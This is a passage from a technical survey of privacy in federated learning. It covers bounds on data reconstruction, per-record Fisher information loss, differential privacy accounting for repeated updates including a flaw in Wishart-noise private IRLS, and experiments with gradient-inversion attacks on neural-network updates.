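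Leakage that is small in total can also be serious for a single record. With more than 20 users and batches of 32 colour photographs, the measured leakage per round fell below 5 percent of the information in a batch. Five percent of a batch is equivalent to 1.6 photographs, and we cannot tell from this measurement alone whether the coordinator learned a little about all 32 or everything about one.

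### Local dataset size and local training

Elkordy and colleagues' theorem covers only one gradient per round. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried to cover local training too in *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a revised version of a 2024 paper.

Their first result compares the number of model parameters $d$ with the $Bp$ unknown values in a batch of $B$ records with $p$ features each. If $d < Bp$ and the update changes smoothly with the data, infinitely many other batches, some arbitrarily close to the real one, produce exactly the same update. For McMahan and colleagues' larger digit network, $d < Bp$ holds when the batch has at least 2,122 images. For a gradient from a logistic regression with 13 features, it holds when the batch has at least two patients.

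The two patients may still be exposed. Zhang and colleagues stress that the other batches may be so similar to the real one that the attacker still gets a good approximation. The result also does not cover features with only a few possible values, or an attacker who sees other updates.

Their second result concerns a score that is 1 when the attacker reconstructs a batch perfectly and lower when the reconstruction is worse. With a probability of at least $1-1/B$, the score is at most

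$$1+\sqrt{\frac{c'^2(\ln 2+\ln B)}{2B}}-\frac{c_a}{2D}\bar\Delta ,$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is how much the site's defence distorts its gradients on average, and $c'$, $c_a$ and $D$ are constants. If the site sends exact gradients, $\bar\Delta$ is zero and the bound is above 1, so it says nothing. With $c'=1$, the distortion term would have to exceed 0.25 for batches of 32, or 0.11 for batches of 256, before the bound ruled anything out.

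The number of local records and the number of local epochs (passes through the data) do not appear in the formula. More records help only if the site uses them to make its batches larger. More epochs raise the distortion the theorem requires, so it does not support the idea that local training protects the data. The theorem also does not address the number of rounds, because the $T$ in its conditions counts the attacker's attempts to improve a reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues caution that a lower bound for larger batches does not establish that the actual leakage falls.

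### A measure for each record

Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021), in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information*, proposed a measure of leakage that can be calculated for each person separately. Suppose a clinic publishes the mean age of its 100 patients after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 years. If one patient were a year older, the mean would rise by 0.01 years. Dividing this change by the standard deviation of the noise gives the *Fisher information loss* for that patient's age, $\eta = 0.1$.

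The Cramér–Rao bound implies that any unbiased estimate of the age has a standard deviation of at least $1/\eta$, or 10 years. With 10,000 patients, the limit would be 1,000 years. If the clinic publishes the mean several times with fresh noise, the squares of the losses add up, so four releases double $\eta$ and halve the limit for the 100 patients to five years.

For a regression with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to its parameters, the loss for record $i$ is

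$$\eta_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\lVert J_i\rVert ,$$

where $J_i$ is the matrix of rates at which the fitted parameters change when the values in that record change. For an ordinary patient, $\eta_i$ falls roughly as $1/n$, like the effect of a single record on a refitted model.

Leakage need not fall for an unusual record as the dataset grows. Suppose a hospital models length of stay for 1,000 patients, using an intercept and one feature, a rare disease that only one of them has. The coefficient for the disease is that patient's stay minus the average stay of the others. With noise of half a day, an attacker who knows who has the disease could estimate that patient's stay to within about half a day. For everyone else, the limit is about 353 days. The average $\eta$ over all the patients corresponds to 207 days, which looks safe. Adding another million patients without the disease would make the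 average look even safer, but would not protect the patient who has it.

Prediction errors would not reveal the problem either, because the model predicts this patient's stay exactly. Hannun and colleagues found the same pattern in regressions on images: some records with a low loss had a high $\eta$, although every record with a low $\eta$ had a low loss. The most exposed images were the most unusual, and the least exposed were typical handwritten 1s and small planes against blue skies. On warfarin and census data, an attacker inferring one attribute did much better on the tenth of people with the highest $\eta$ than on the tenth with the lowest.

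Reweighting the records until they all had the same $\eta$ raised the average $\eta$ from 0.26 to 0.30 in a linear model for classifying planes and cars, but it better protected the most exposed records. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that privacy had worsened.

The measure requires noisy parameters, because $\eta$ is infinite for exact ones. It also covers only unbiased estimates, but a real attacker can make a better, biased guess by using prior knowledge, such as the plausible range of human ages.

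A more recent bound accounts for such knowledge. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) derives it for sites that encrypt part of each gradient, and corrects an inconsistency in an earlier proof. For a single unknown value, the attacker's mean squared error is at least $1/(F+P)$, where $F$ is the Fisher information in the release and $P$ measures what the attacker knew beforehand. If patients' ages follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 years, $P$ is 1/400. The attacker's typical error is then at least 8.9 years at the clinic with 100 patients and 20 years at the one with 10,000, where the published mean is almost useless for guessing one patient's age.

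### Attacks that get past earlier limits

A malicious coordinator can guarantee success by running enough rounds. In *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025), the coordinator uses the units of a network's first layer to divide the records into slices, which it cuts more finely each round until every record is alone in its slice. The layer must have at least as many units as there are records. The number of rounds needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. If the layer is still wide enough and the records are no closer together, a hundred times as many records adds at most about 14 rounds. A large local dataset is therefore weak protection against a coordinator that can keep choosing the parameters.

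Some published limits apply only to certain methods of attack. Researchers had derived upper bounds on how much of a batch an attacker could recover by solving for the records directly. Earlier attacks of this kind recovered only about half of a batch of 100 from one round, even when the attacker chose the network's parameters. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that exceeded those bounds. It uses peeling, a technique from error-correcting codes that solves for one unknown and subtracts it from the remaining mixtures, which may leave another unknown on its own. An attacker who only watched an honestly trained network recovered 94 to 100 percent of ImageNet batches of up to 128 photographs. If the earlier bounds are correct, the new attack must fall outside their assumptions.

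## Differential privacy for repeated updates

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn about a single record, whatever method or outside knowledge the attacker has. Hospitals need this broad protection because a new attacker may use a different method. To provide it, a site adds random noise to everything it sends. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially when the fit takes many rounds or the site has few records.

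Call two datasets *neighbours* if replacing one record turns one into the other. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta .$$

*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) gives the same definition but counts datasets as neighbours when one has an extra record. The guarantee is called *pure* if $\delta=0$. Under a pure guarantee with $\varepsilon=0.1$, replacing a patient's record makes any output at most 10.5 percent more likely. A positive $\delta$ allows this bound to fail in rare cases.

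The amount of noise depends on the *sensitivity* of the statistic $f$, the most that replacing one record can change it:

$$\Delta = \max_{D,D'} \lVert f(D)-f(D')\rVert .$$

The Laplace mechanism adds noise of scale $\Delta/\varepsilon$ to each entry, with $\Delta$ measured as the sum of the absolute changes. Suppose a clinic caps ages at 100 and publishes the mean age of its 100 patients. Replacing one patient changes the mean by at most one year, so $\varepsilon=1$ requires noise of scale 1, which has a standard deviation of about 1.4 years. With 10,000 patients, the standard deviation would be about five days.

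### What a given ε means for reconstruction

Suppose an attacker knows every record but one and has $M$ equally likely candidates for what is missing. It follows from the definition that, under a pure guarantee, the attacker picks the right one with probability at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+M-1}.$$

An attacker who often guesses 70 when the patient is 70 must also guess 70 fairly often when the patient is some other age, and those wrong guesses limit the success rate.

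| ε | Yes-or-no attribute | Age, 100 possible values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 2.4% |
| 4.24 | 98.6% | 41% |

If some candidates are more likely than others, the release can multiply the attacker's best success rate by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The baseline success rate includes whatever the attacker could learn from everyone else's records, so differential privacy would not have stopped the warfarin attack from exploiting the real connection between genes and dose.

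### Adding up the losses

Dinur and Nissim's theorem shows that many fairly accurate answers can together expose a dataset, so a privacy guarantee for the whole fitting process must cover every release. Under *basic composition*, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so ten releases with $\varepsilon=0.1$ each give a total of 1.

*Advanced composition* often gives a smaller total. The *privacy loss* of an output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two datasets. It is positive for some outputs and negative for others, so over many releases the losses partly cancel. As Annamalai states the theorem, $k$ releases that are each $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private are together $(\tilde\varepsilon,\,k\delta+\delta')$-private, where

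$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} + k\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

The second term bounds the sum of the average losses, and the first allows for bad luck. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta'=10^{-5}$, the totals are:

| Releases | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20.2 |

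Advanced composition starts to help after about 25 releases. A logistic regression that converges in six rounds and releases a gradient and a Hessian in each makes only 12. A neural network trained for hundreds of rounds benefits much more.

*Concentrated* differential privacy keeps track of how the loss is distributed. In the version that Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Differentially Private Convex Optimization via Second-Order Methods*, use, a procedure has parameter $\rho$ if, for every $\alpha>1$,

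$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{D'}\!\left[\left(\frac{p_D}{p_{D'}}\right)^{\alpha}\right] \le \rho\alpha ,$$

where $p_D$ and $p_{D'}$ are the output's probability densities under the two datasets. The left-hand side is the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$, and larger values of $\alpha$ give more weight to rare, large losses. The values of $\rho$ add up over releases. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, $\rho=\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$, with $\Delta$ now measured as ordinary distance. The noise in each round therefore has to grow only with the square root of the number of rounds. A total $\rho$ of 0.02 is enough for $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$.

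### A private version of IRLS

In *A note on privacy preserving iteratively reweighted least squares*, Park and Welling (2016) applied this accounting to IRLS. Their method fits a linear regression, not a logistic one, by minimising the sum of the absolute errors. Each record's weight is one divided by the size of its current error. A perfectly predicted record would have an infinite weight, so they cap the weights at a constant, here called $c$. (Logistic regression needs no cap, because its weights never exceed 1/4.) They also assume that each record's feature vector has length at most 1 and that outcomes lie between −1 and 1.

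With $N$ records and the weights in a diagonal matrix $S$, each round uses two statistics:

$$A=\tfrac1N X^\top S y, \qquad B=\tfrac1N X^\top S X, \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = B^{-1}A .$$

Park and Welling add noise to $A$ and $B$ separately, then compute the new parameters from the noisy versions. This last step causes no further privacy loss, because a calculation that uses only the noisy versions cannot reveal more about the records than those versions already do.

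A record with $d$ features contributes entries to $A$ whose absolute values add up to at most $c\sqrt d/N$. Replacing the record removes one such contribution and adds another, so the sensitivity is $2c\sqrt d/N$. Over $J$ rounds there are $2J$ noisy statistics. To keep the average total privacy loss at about $\varepsilon$, Park and Welling give each statistic its own guarantee of $\varepsilon'=\sqrt{\varepsilon/J}$. The Laplace noise on $A$ then has scale

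$$\frac{2c\sqrt d}{N\varepsilon'} = \frac{2c\sqrt{dJ}}{N\sqrt{\varepsilon}} .$$

The experiments used $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.9$. If the fit takes five rounds, the noise scale is about $0.149c$ for 100 records and $0.00149c$ for 10,000. Since $A$ has length at most $c$, its ten entries cannot all be larger than $0.32c$. The noise at 100 records has a standard deviation of $0.21c$, so it hides much of the signal. Matching the noise at 10,000 records would require an $\varepsilon'$ of 42 for each statistic, which is too large to give meaningful protection. Small datasets, which are the most exposed, therefore also have their statistics distorted the most for the same level of privacy.

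Basic composition would give each of the ten statistics a budget of 0.09, which raises the noise scale at 100 records to $0.703c$ but provides a stronger guarantee. Under Park and Welling's method, the 0.9 refers to the average privacy loss, and ten releases with $\varepsilon'=0.424$ add up to an ordinary $\varepsilon$ of 4.24. At that level, the definition alone does not rule out an attacker who gets a yes-or-no attribute right 98.6 percent of the time.

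Their derivation also drops some positive terms from a series. The formula they start from allows an average loss as high as 1.12, but the sharper formula in the advanced composition theorem gives 0.89, so the omission does no harm. A mistake in the noise for $B$ is much more serious.

### Noise that can only add

For $B$, Park and Welling use noise of the form $ZZ^\top$, where $Z$ is a matrix with $d+1$ columns of normally distributed random numbers. This noise has a *Wishart* distribution and is always positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. This property keeps the noisy $B$ invertible but also breaks the privacy guarantee.

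With one feature, $B$ is a single number and the noise is always positive. Suppose $B$ is 0.50 for one dataset and 0.49 for its neighbour. If the site sends 0.495, the attacker can rule out the first dataset, because the noise could not have lowered 0.50. Pure differential privacy does not allow any output to rule out a dataset in this way. In their proof, Park and Welling compare the output's probability densities under the two datasets but do not check that both are positive.

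This would happen often. With one feature, the noise has an exponential distribution with mean $c/(N\varepsilon')$, and one record can change $B$ by up to $c/N$. If a record changes $B$ by that maximum, an output from the dataset with the smaller $B$ rules out the other dataset with probability $1-e^{-\varepsilon'}$, or 35 percent in the example. The probability is the same with ten features. If the record had the maximum weight in all five rounds, the attacker would have an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one such output.

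Park and Welling took this step from a 2016 paper by Hafiz Imtiaz and Anand Sarwate. Sarwate withdrew that paper's method in a blog post, *Retraction for Symmetric Matrix Perturbation for Differentially-Private Principal Component Analysis, ICASSP 2016* (2017), where he called Wishart noise "blatantly non-private" and gave a similar counterexample. He added that *Wishart Mechanism for Differentially Private Principal Components Analysis* (2015), which had claimed a pure guarantee with less noise than the Laplace mechanism, contained a similar error. The private IRLS algorithm therefore lacks its stated guarantee, although its treatment of $A$ is sound.

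One repair is to add much more Wishart noise. Sheffet (2015), in *Private Approximations of the 2nd-Moment Matrix Using Existing Techniques in Linear Regression*, proved an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee for Wishart noise when $Z$ has enough columns. With ten features, $\varepsilon'=0.424$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the theorem's suggested constants lead to 2,016 columns instead of 11. The site could subtract the known average of this noise, but with 100 records, each diagonal entry of $B$ would still typically be off by about $0.63c$, while the ten true diagonal entries add up to at most $c$.

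d'Orsi and Novikov (2025), in *On Purely Private Covariance Estimation*, give a replacement that keeps the pure guarantee. They draw a noise matrix $Z$ with probability density proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\varepsilon' \lVert Z\rVert_*/\Delta\right),$$

where $\lVert Z\rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values and $\Delta$ is the most that replacing one record can change $B$ on the same measure. For private IRLS, $\Delta$ is $2c/N$. Every matrix is possible under every dataset, so no output rules one out. For $n$ records of length at most 1, the largest error is of order $d/(\varepsilon n)$. No method with a pure guarantee can do better, up to a constant, when $n$ is at least $d^2/\varepsilon$.

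In the example with 100 records, the average singular value of this noise would be $0.47c$, while the average eigenvalue of $B$ is at most $0.1c$. With 10,000 records, the noise's average singular value would be $0.0047c$. d'Orsi and Novikov reduce the error for small datasets by shrinking the noisy matrix until its singular values add up to a plausible total. The resulting matrix can still have negative eigenvalues, which may move the next iterate in the wrong direction.

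### When the attacker sees only the last iterate

Composition assumes that the attacker sees every release. This is true of a coordinator, but it overstates the privacy loss when the attacker receives only the finished model. Suppose two noisy fits start from the same point and use neighbouring datasets. Each step pushes their iterates slightly apart, but in a well-behaved problem it also pulls both towards a solution and adds fresh noise that masks earlier differences.

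Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, proved that the loss then levels off. After $K$ steps, their bound on the Rényi divergence for the last iterate, and the bound from composition for all the iterates, are

$$\frac{\alpha S^2}{\lambda\sigma^2 n^2}\left(1-e^{-\lambda\eta K/2}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\alpha S^2\,\eta K}{4\sigma^2n^2},$$

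where $S$ is the most one record can change the sum of the gradients, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The result holds under these conditions:

- The fit uses gradient descent on all the records, with a small enough learning rate and a random starting point.
- The loss is smooth, so its gradient changes gradually.
- The loss is also *strongly convex*: it curves upwards by at least $\lambda$ in every direction. Logistic regression guarantees this only with a penalty on large parameters.
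- The attacker never sees the earlier iterates.

Chourasia and colleagues also constructed a case in which the privacy loss is within a factor of four of their bound at every step. With $\lambda=1$ and their learning rate of 0.02, their bound becomes tighter than the one from composition only after about 160 steps, and by 1,000 steps it is one-fifth as large. A regression that takes five or six rounds would gain nothing from such a theorem, even one that covered Newton's method.

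Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed the need for strong convexity and allowed random batches. The loss must still be convex and smooth, and the program must keep the parameters inside a region of limited diameter $D$. If no record's gradient is longer than $L$, the divergence after $T$ steps is at most about

$$\alpha\,T^{*}\left(\frac{L}{n\sigma}\right)^{2},$$

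where $T^{*}$ is either $T$ or $Dn/(L\eta)$, whichever is smaller.

Two fits can never be more than $D$ apart, however different their data, so only the last $Dn/(L\eta)$ steps count toward the privacy loss. With $D=L=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the loss stops growing after roughly 1,000 steps for 100 records and 100,000 steps for 10,000 records. It levels off sooner for the smaller dataset, but at a level 100 times as high.

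Neural network losses are generally not convex. Annamalai constructed a non-convex loss for which the final iterate reveals exactly as much as all the iterates together, so no guarantee that the final iterate leaks less can hold for every non-convex loss. The gradient of this loss stores the evidence from each step in the next iterate, and an experimental attack matched the theoretical limit. The loss is artificial, and earlier tests with ordinary losses had generally found that the final iterate leaks less than composition allows.

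Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, proved that the loss does level off for many non-convex problems, though later and at a higher level. They again need a bounded region, and a weaker form of smoothness:

$$\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\rVert \le L\lVert x-y\rVert^{\lambda},\qquad 0<\lambda\le 1 ,$$

where $L$ and $\lambda$ are now constants that describe how abruptly the gradient can change. Annamalai rules out a guarantee for all loss functions, while Chien and Li give one for a restricted class, so the results do not conflict. Chien and Li do not claim that neural networks in general belong to this class.

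A fit can also get by with a single draw of noise. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, study regularised generalized linear models, including logistic regression. They draw a random vector $z$ before the fit and add it to every gradient:

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta\,(\nabla F(w_k)+z), \qquad w_0=0 .$$

Once the fit has run long enough, more steps do not weaken the privacy guarantee for the last iterate. But the theorem cannot give an $\varepsilon$ below a certain minimum, however much noise the site adds. Part of that minimum depends on the number of records. For logistic regression with feature vectors of length at most 1 and a penalty of 0.01, this part is 0.22 for 100 records and 0.0025 for 10,000.

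This method would fail against a coordinator that sees the iterates, because

$$w_2-2w_1=\eta\,(\nabla F(0)-\nabla F(w_1)),$$

which contains no noise. The coordinator can cancel $z$ just as it can cancel a mask that sites reuse in every round.

### Private fits with fewer rounds

Newton's method needs few rounds, which should make it easy to protect. In *Differentially private inference via noisy optimization*, Avella-Medina, Bradshaw and Loh (2021) fitted a simulated linear regression with noisy versions of Newton's method and gradient descent. They planned 8 steps for the first and 80 for the second, with the same overall guarantee of $\mu=2$ on the *Gaussian differential privacy* scale. A guarantee of $\mu$ means that telling two neighbours apart is at least as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means differ by $\mu$. An attacker choosing between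 two equally likely neighbours is right at most 69 percent of the time for $\mu=1$ and 84 percent for $\mu=2$.

Newton's method also needs noise in the Hessian, which is inverted to compute the next step, so a little noise in a small eigenvalue can change the step enormously. When Ganesh and colleagues tested Avella-Medina and colleagues' method on logistic regressions, it did not converge with full Newton steps. With a step-size rule that broke the privacy guarantee, it reached a low error only when $\varepsilon$ was large.

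Ganesh and colleagues instead add noise to the gradient, raise the Hessian's small eigenvalues to a safe minimum, compute the step and add noise to the result. On four datasets, the method reached its best result in about 3 to 38 times less computing time than private gradient descent. They chose the number of steps by looking at the data, without counting this against the privacy budget. Their algorithm also assumes that one party holds all the records and can compute with the exact Hessian, so it would not protect a hospital that has to send its Hessian to a coordinator.

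Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Differentially private distributed logistic regression using private and public data*, designed a method for hospitals in that position. They assume that a few patients have agreed to make their records public. The coordinator computes the Hessian from those records alone, so the hospitals send only noisy gradients. If a fit takes $l$ rounds, each round gets an equal share of the budget, $\varepsilon/l$. The noise each hospital adds is a random vector with an average length of

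$$\frac{2Mpl}{\varepsilon},$$

where $p$ is the number of features and $M$ the maximum length of a record. Doubling the number of rounds doubles the noise in each. The noise doesn't depend on the number of patients, but the gradient is a sum over patients, so a small hospital's gradient is easier to drown out.

In tests on 8,668 hospital discharges, the method did best with fewer than three rounds and got worse with more. It starts from a model fitted to the public records, which is closer to the final model than an ordinary starting point. When Ji and colleagues divided the same records among more hospitals, accuracy fell because every hospital had to add its own noise. The method did best with an $\varepsilon$ of at least 1 and about 1 to 5 percent of the records public. With more public records, the hospitals could do as well by fitting the model to those alone.

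A site can also use less of its privacy budget by using a fixed matrix throughout the fit. *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features* (2022) reports that Newton's method for logistic regression performed better than least squares without privacy but worse with privacy, especially at low $\varepsilon$. Least squares needs a noisy Hessian only once, while Newton's method needs a new one in every round. The constant Hessian that Shi and colleagues used for logistic regression would have the same advantage, so a site would release six noisy statistics over five rounds instead of ten.

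### Accuracy at small sites

If hospitals do not trust the coordinator, each must add enough noise to protect its own update. Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, analyse this case. For a fit of $K$ gradient rounds in which no record's gradient is longer than $b$, site $i$ adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation

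$$\sigma_i=\frac{2b\sqrt K}{\mu n_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the size of its local dataset. Averaging over $m$ equal sites reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt m$. A trusted coordinator could add noise once to the pooled gradient, and would need $\sqrt m$ times less than remains after averaging. With 100 hospitals, distrust therefore makes the noise in the combined gradient ten times as large.

Auddy and colleagues also proved a limit on the accuracy of any such iterative method. With $d$ parameters and $N=mn$ records spread evenly over the sites, the mean squared error is at least of the order of

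$$\frac{d}{N}+\frac{md^2}{N^2\mu^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term is the ordinary sampling error, and the second is the cost of privacy. The second term divided by the first is $d/(n\mu^2)$, which depends on the number of records at each site but not on the number of sites. Recruiting more small hospitals reduces both kinds of error equally, so privacy remains just as large a share of the total.

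For the 14-parameter heart-disease model in NVIDIA's example, and ignoring constants as well, privacy adds more error than sampling does at sites with fewer than about 14 records if $\mu=1$, or about 56 if $\mu=0.5$. A network of sites like the Swiss one, which has 30 patients, would therefore lose more accuracy to privacy than to sampling at the stricter setting of $\mu=0.5$.

The number of rounds still matters. In simulated Poisson and logistic regressions, more iterations first reduced the error and then increased it, because the extra noise eventually outweighed the improvement in the fit. Auddy and colleagues propose FedNewton, which needs only two rounds. The sites train locally and average their parameters. Each site then takes one Newton step on its own data, and they average again without any site sending its Hessian.

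When every site holds the same number of records, $n$, FedNewton comes close to the best possible error if the number of sites is much smaller than $n^2$. Plain federated averaging needs the number of sites to be much smaller than $n$. With 30 records per site, that means far fewer than 900 sites for FedNewton and far fewer than 30 for plain averaging.

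## Experiments: attacks on neural-network updates

A coordinator that receives the gradient computed from a single photograph can try to reconstruct the photograph. It has a copy of the network, so it can compute the gradient for any other image and adjust that image until the two gradients match. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an optimization-based attack and distinguishes it from generative attacks, which use a neural network that produces images, and analytic attacks, which solve for the records using the structure of the gradient.

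### Matching the gradient

An optimization-based attack needs only an honest-but-curious coordinator. The attacker takes these steps:

1. Work out the labels from the gradient.
2. Start with one image of random noise for each record in the batch.
3. Compute the gradient of these dummy images and measure how far it is from the real one.
4. Change the pixels slightly to reduce the difference, and repeat thousands of times.

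If $g$ is the observed gradient, the attacker is looking for

$$\min_{x'}\ \mathcal{D}\big(\nabla_w L(x',y'),\,g\big)+\lambda R(x'),$$

where $x'$ are the dummy images, $y'$ the labels, $\mathcal D$ a measure of distance and $R$ a penalty on images that look unnatural.

An attacker can recover the labels in a batch from the gradient of the last layer. In a standard classifier, the gradient for a class's intercept is the average predicted probability of that class minus the share of the batch that belongs to it. Suppose an untrained network with ten classes gives each a probability of about 0.1, and the intercept gradient for "cat" is −0.05 in a batch of 20 images. Cats then make up about 0.15 of the batch, or three images. A batch of one record is even easier, because only the true label has a negative gradient.

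The first version of this attack, published by Zhu, Liu and Han in 2019, used the squared distance between gradients and no penalty. Geiping and colleagues compared only the gradients' directions and penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, because photographs are mostly smooth. Later attacks also used the mean and variance of each internal feature over the batch (batch-normalization statistics), which sites don't normally have to send.

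Researchers usually measure image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. At 20 dB, the typical pixel is off by 10 percent of the range from black to white. At 40 dB it is off by 1 percent, and at 100 dB by 0.001 percent.

Guo and colleagues tested Geiping and colleagues' attack on ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. From one gradient of four small colour photographs, the attack reconstructed the images at 22 dB when their labels differed, but only 14 dB when they all had the same label. Images with the same label have similar gradients, so the attacker cannot easily tell which image contributed what. Training also makes images harder to separate, because a well-trained network gives more similar gradients for different images. Deeper networks are harder to attack too, and a single image in ResNet-50 was safer than a batch of 64 in ResNet-18.

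The same paper proves that an upper bound on the attack's error grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. The proof assumes that the matching problem is strongly convex, which is not generally true of neural networks. The bound can also rise without the error rising, so the experiments are better evidence that large batches and detailed images hinder this attack.

### Searching with an image generator

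Generative attacks adjust a much shorter list of numbers, $z$, instead of the pixels, and a trained generator $G$ turns $z$ into an image. The attacker works out the label, chooses a random $z$, computes the gradient that the image $G(z)$ produces, and adjusts $z$ until that gradient is close to the real one. This attacker can also be honest-but-curious, but needs a generator trained on similar images.

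The results are easy to overrate because every candidate looks like a real photograph. Guo and colleagues replaced the real gradient with random noise and still got images similar to the originals, as long as the attacker knew the labels, because the generator was producing a typical member of the right class. With a generator trained on ImageNet, the results for a different set of photographs, CIFAR-100, did not resemble the originals.

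An attacker can instead adjust the generator's parameters. This recovered actual pixels, but only from networks with sigmoid activations, which few current models use. Guo and colleagues explain that a sigmoid is almost a straight line over the range of inputs it usually receives, so it distorts the data little. An attacker can also train a network on public data to turn gradients directly into images, but this works only if the public data resemble the site's.

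Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, found that attacks failed to reconstruct details that carried crucial private information, and that generators did worse on images unlike their training data. In medical images, the details an attack misses may be the private ones. For example, a reconstructed chest X-ray that looks convincing but shows the wrong lesion would tell an attacker little about the patient.

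### Solving for records without altering the model

Analytic attacks can recover training records exactly, apart from rounding errors. When only one record activates a unit, dividing the unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers that record. Recent attacks also use units that several records activate.

For a fully connected layer, the gradient of the weights is the product of two matrices,

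$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=DX^\top .$$

Each column of $X$ is a record, and the matching column of $D$ contains that record's contribution to each unit. The attacker can easily factor the gradient into some pair of matrices $A$ and $C$ of the right size. But $AQ$ and $Q^{-1}C$ have the same product as $A$ and $C$ for every invertible matrix $Q$, so the attacker still has to find the right $Q$.

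The zeros in $D$ make this possible. A record contributes zero to any ReLU unit it doesn't activate, so about half of the entries are zero. Suppose one patient contributes (1, 0, 2, 0) to four units and another contributes (0, 3, 0, 1). Their sum, (1, 3, 2, 1), has no zeros, and neither does any other mixture of the two. The attacker therefore looks for ways to combine the columns of $A$ that produce many zeros.

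An earlier attack, SPEAR, did this by random guessing, which took too long for batches of more than about 24 records. *SPEAR++* (2025) instead minimises the sum of the absolute values in the combined column, which tends to produce zeros, and repeats this from a million random starting points. It then runs the recovered records through the layer to check that they switch off the right units.

The attacker in these tests is honest-but-curious and sees one gradient from an unaltered network with three hidden layers. A batch counted as recovered if its reconstructed images averaged more than 90 dB, a practically exact match. With 1,000 units per layer, the attack recovered every batch of 65 CIFAR-10 images, 41 percent of batches of 100 and no batches of 150. With 4,000 units per layer, it recovered every batch of 150, and a different search method recovered 77 percent of batches of 210.

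The method requires a batch no larger than the number of features or the number of units, which restricts the attacker much more with tabular data than with images.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi avoid that condition by recovering records one at a time. Suppose three patients are aged 40, 50 and 70, and three units compute age minus 30, age minus 45 and age minus 60. Only the 70-year-old activates the last unit, so the attacker recovers that record first. The attacker then runs the record through a copy of the network to compute its contribution to the other two units, and subtracts that contribution. This leaves only the 50-year-old's contribution in the "minus 45" unit, so the attacker can recover that record next. Subtracting its contribution from the "minus 30" unit then reveals the 40-year-old's record.

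To subtract a record, the attacker needs its label, because the label affects its gradient. If a record with label $y$ is alone at unit $j$, that unit's intercept gradient is

$$h_j=\frac1B\left(\sum_k p_kJ_{kj}-J_{yj}\right),$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $p_k$ the predicted probability of class $k$, and $J_{kj}$ the rate at which the score for class $k$ changes with the input to unit $j$. The attacker can compute everything on the right except $y$, so they try every label and keep the one that fits. If no label fits, the supposed record is a mixture, and the attacker rejects it. This check is essential, since subtracting a false record would corrupt everything recovered afterwards.

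The honest-but-curious version used one gradient from an unaltered two-layer network with 1,000 ReLU units and random initial weights. It recovered these shares of the records:

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| Phone motion-sensor records | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
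| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Larger batches reduced the number of photographs the attack recovered, as well as the percentage. It recovered about 121 photographs from ImageNet batches of 128, about 45 from batches of 256, and about seven from batches of 1,024. When there are too many records per unit, the peeling runs out of units that contain only one remaining record.

The attack extracts unusual records first, because they activate units that ordinary records don't. In a batch of 256 on a similar unaltered network, it extracted 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 records in five passes and then stalled. The images extracted early tended to be dark or odd-looking. A patient with an unusual record may therefore get little protection from a batch size that protects most other people.

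Both attacks require a fully connected layer followed by ReLUs. If convolutional layers come before it, *SPEAR++* recovers only the features they extract. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave convolutional first layers to future work. They also ran their tests in 64-bit arithmetic. Networks often train with 32 bits or fewer, and rounding errors could then spread from one subtraction to the next.

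### When the coordinator alters the model

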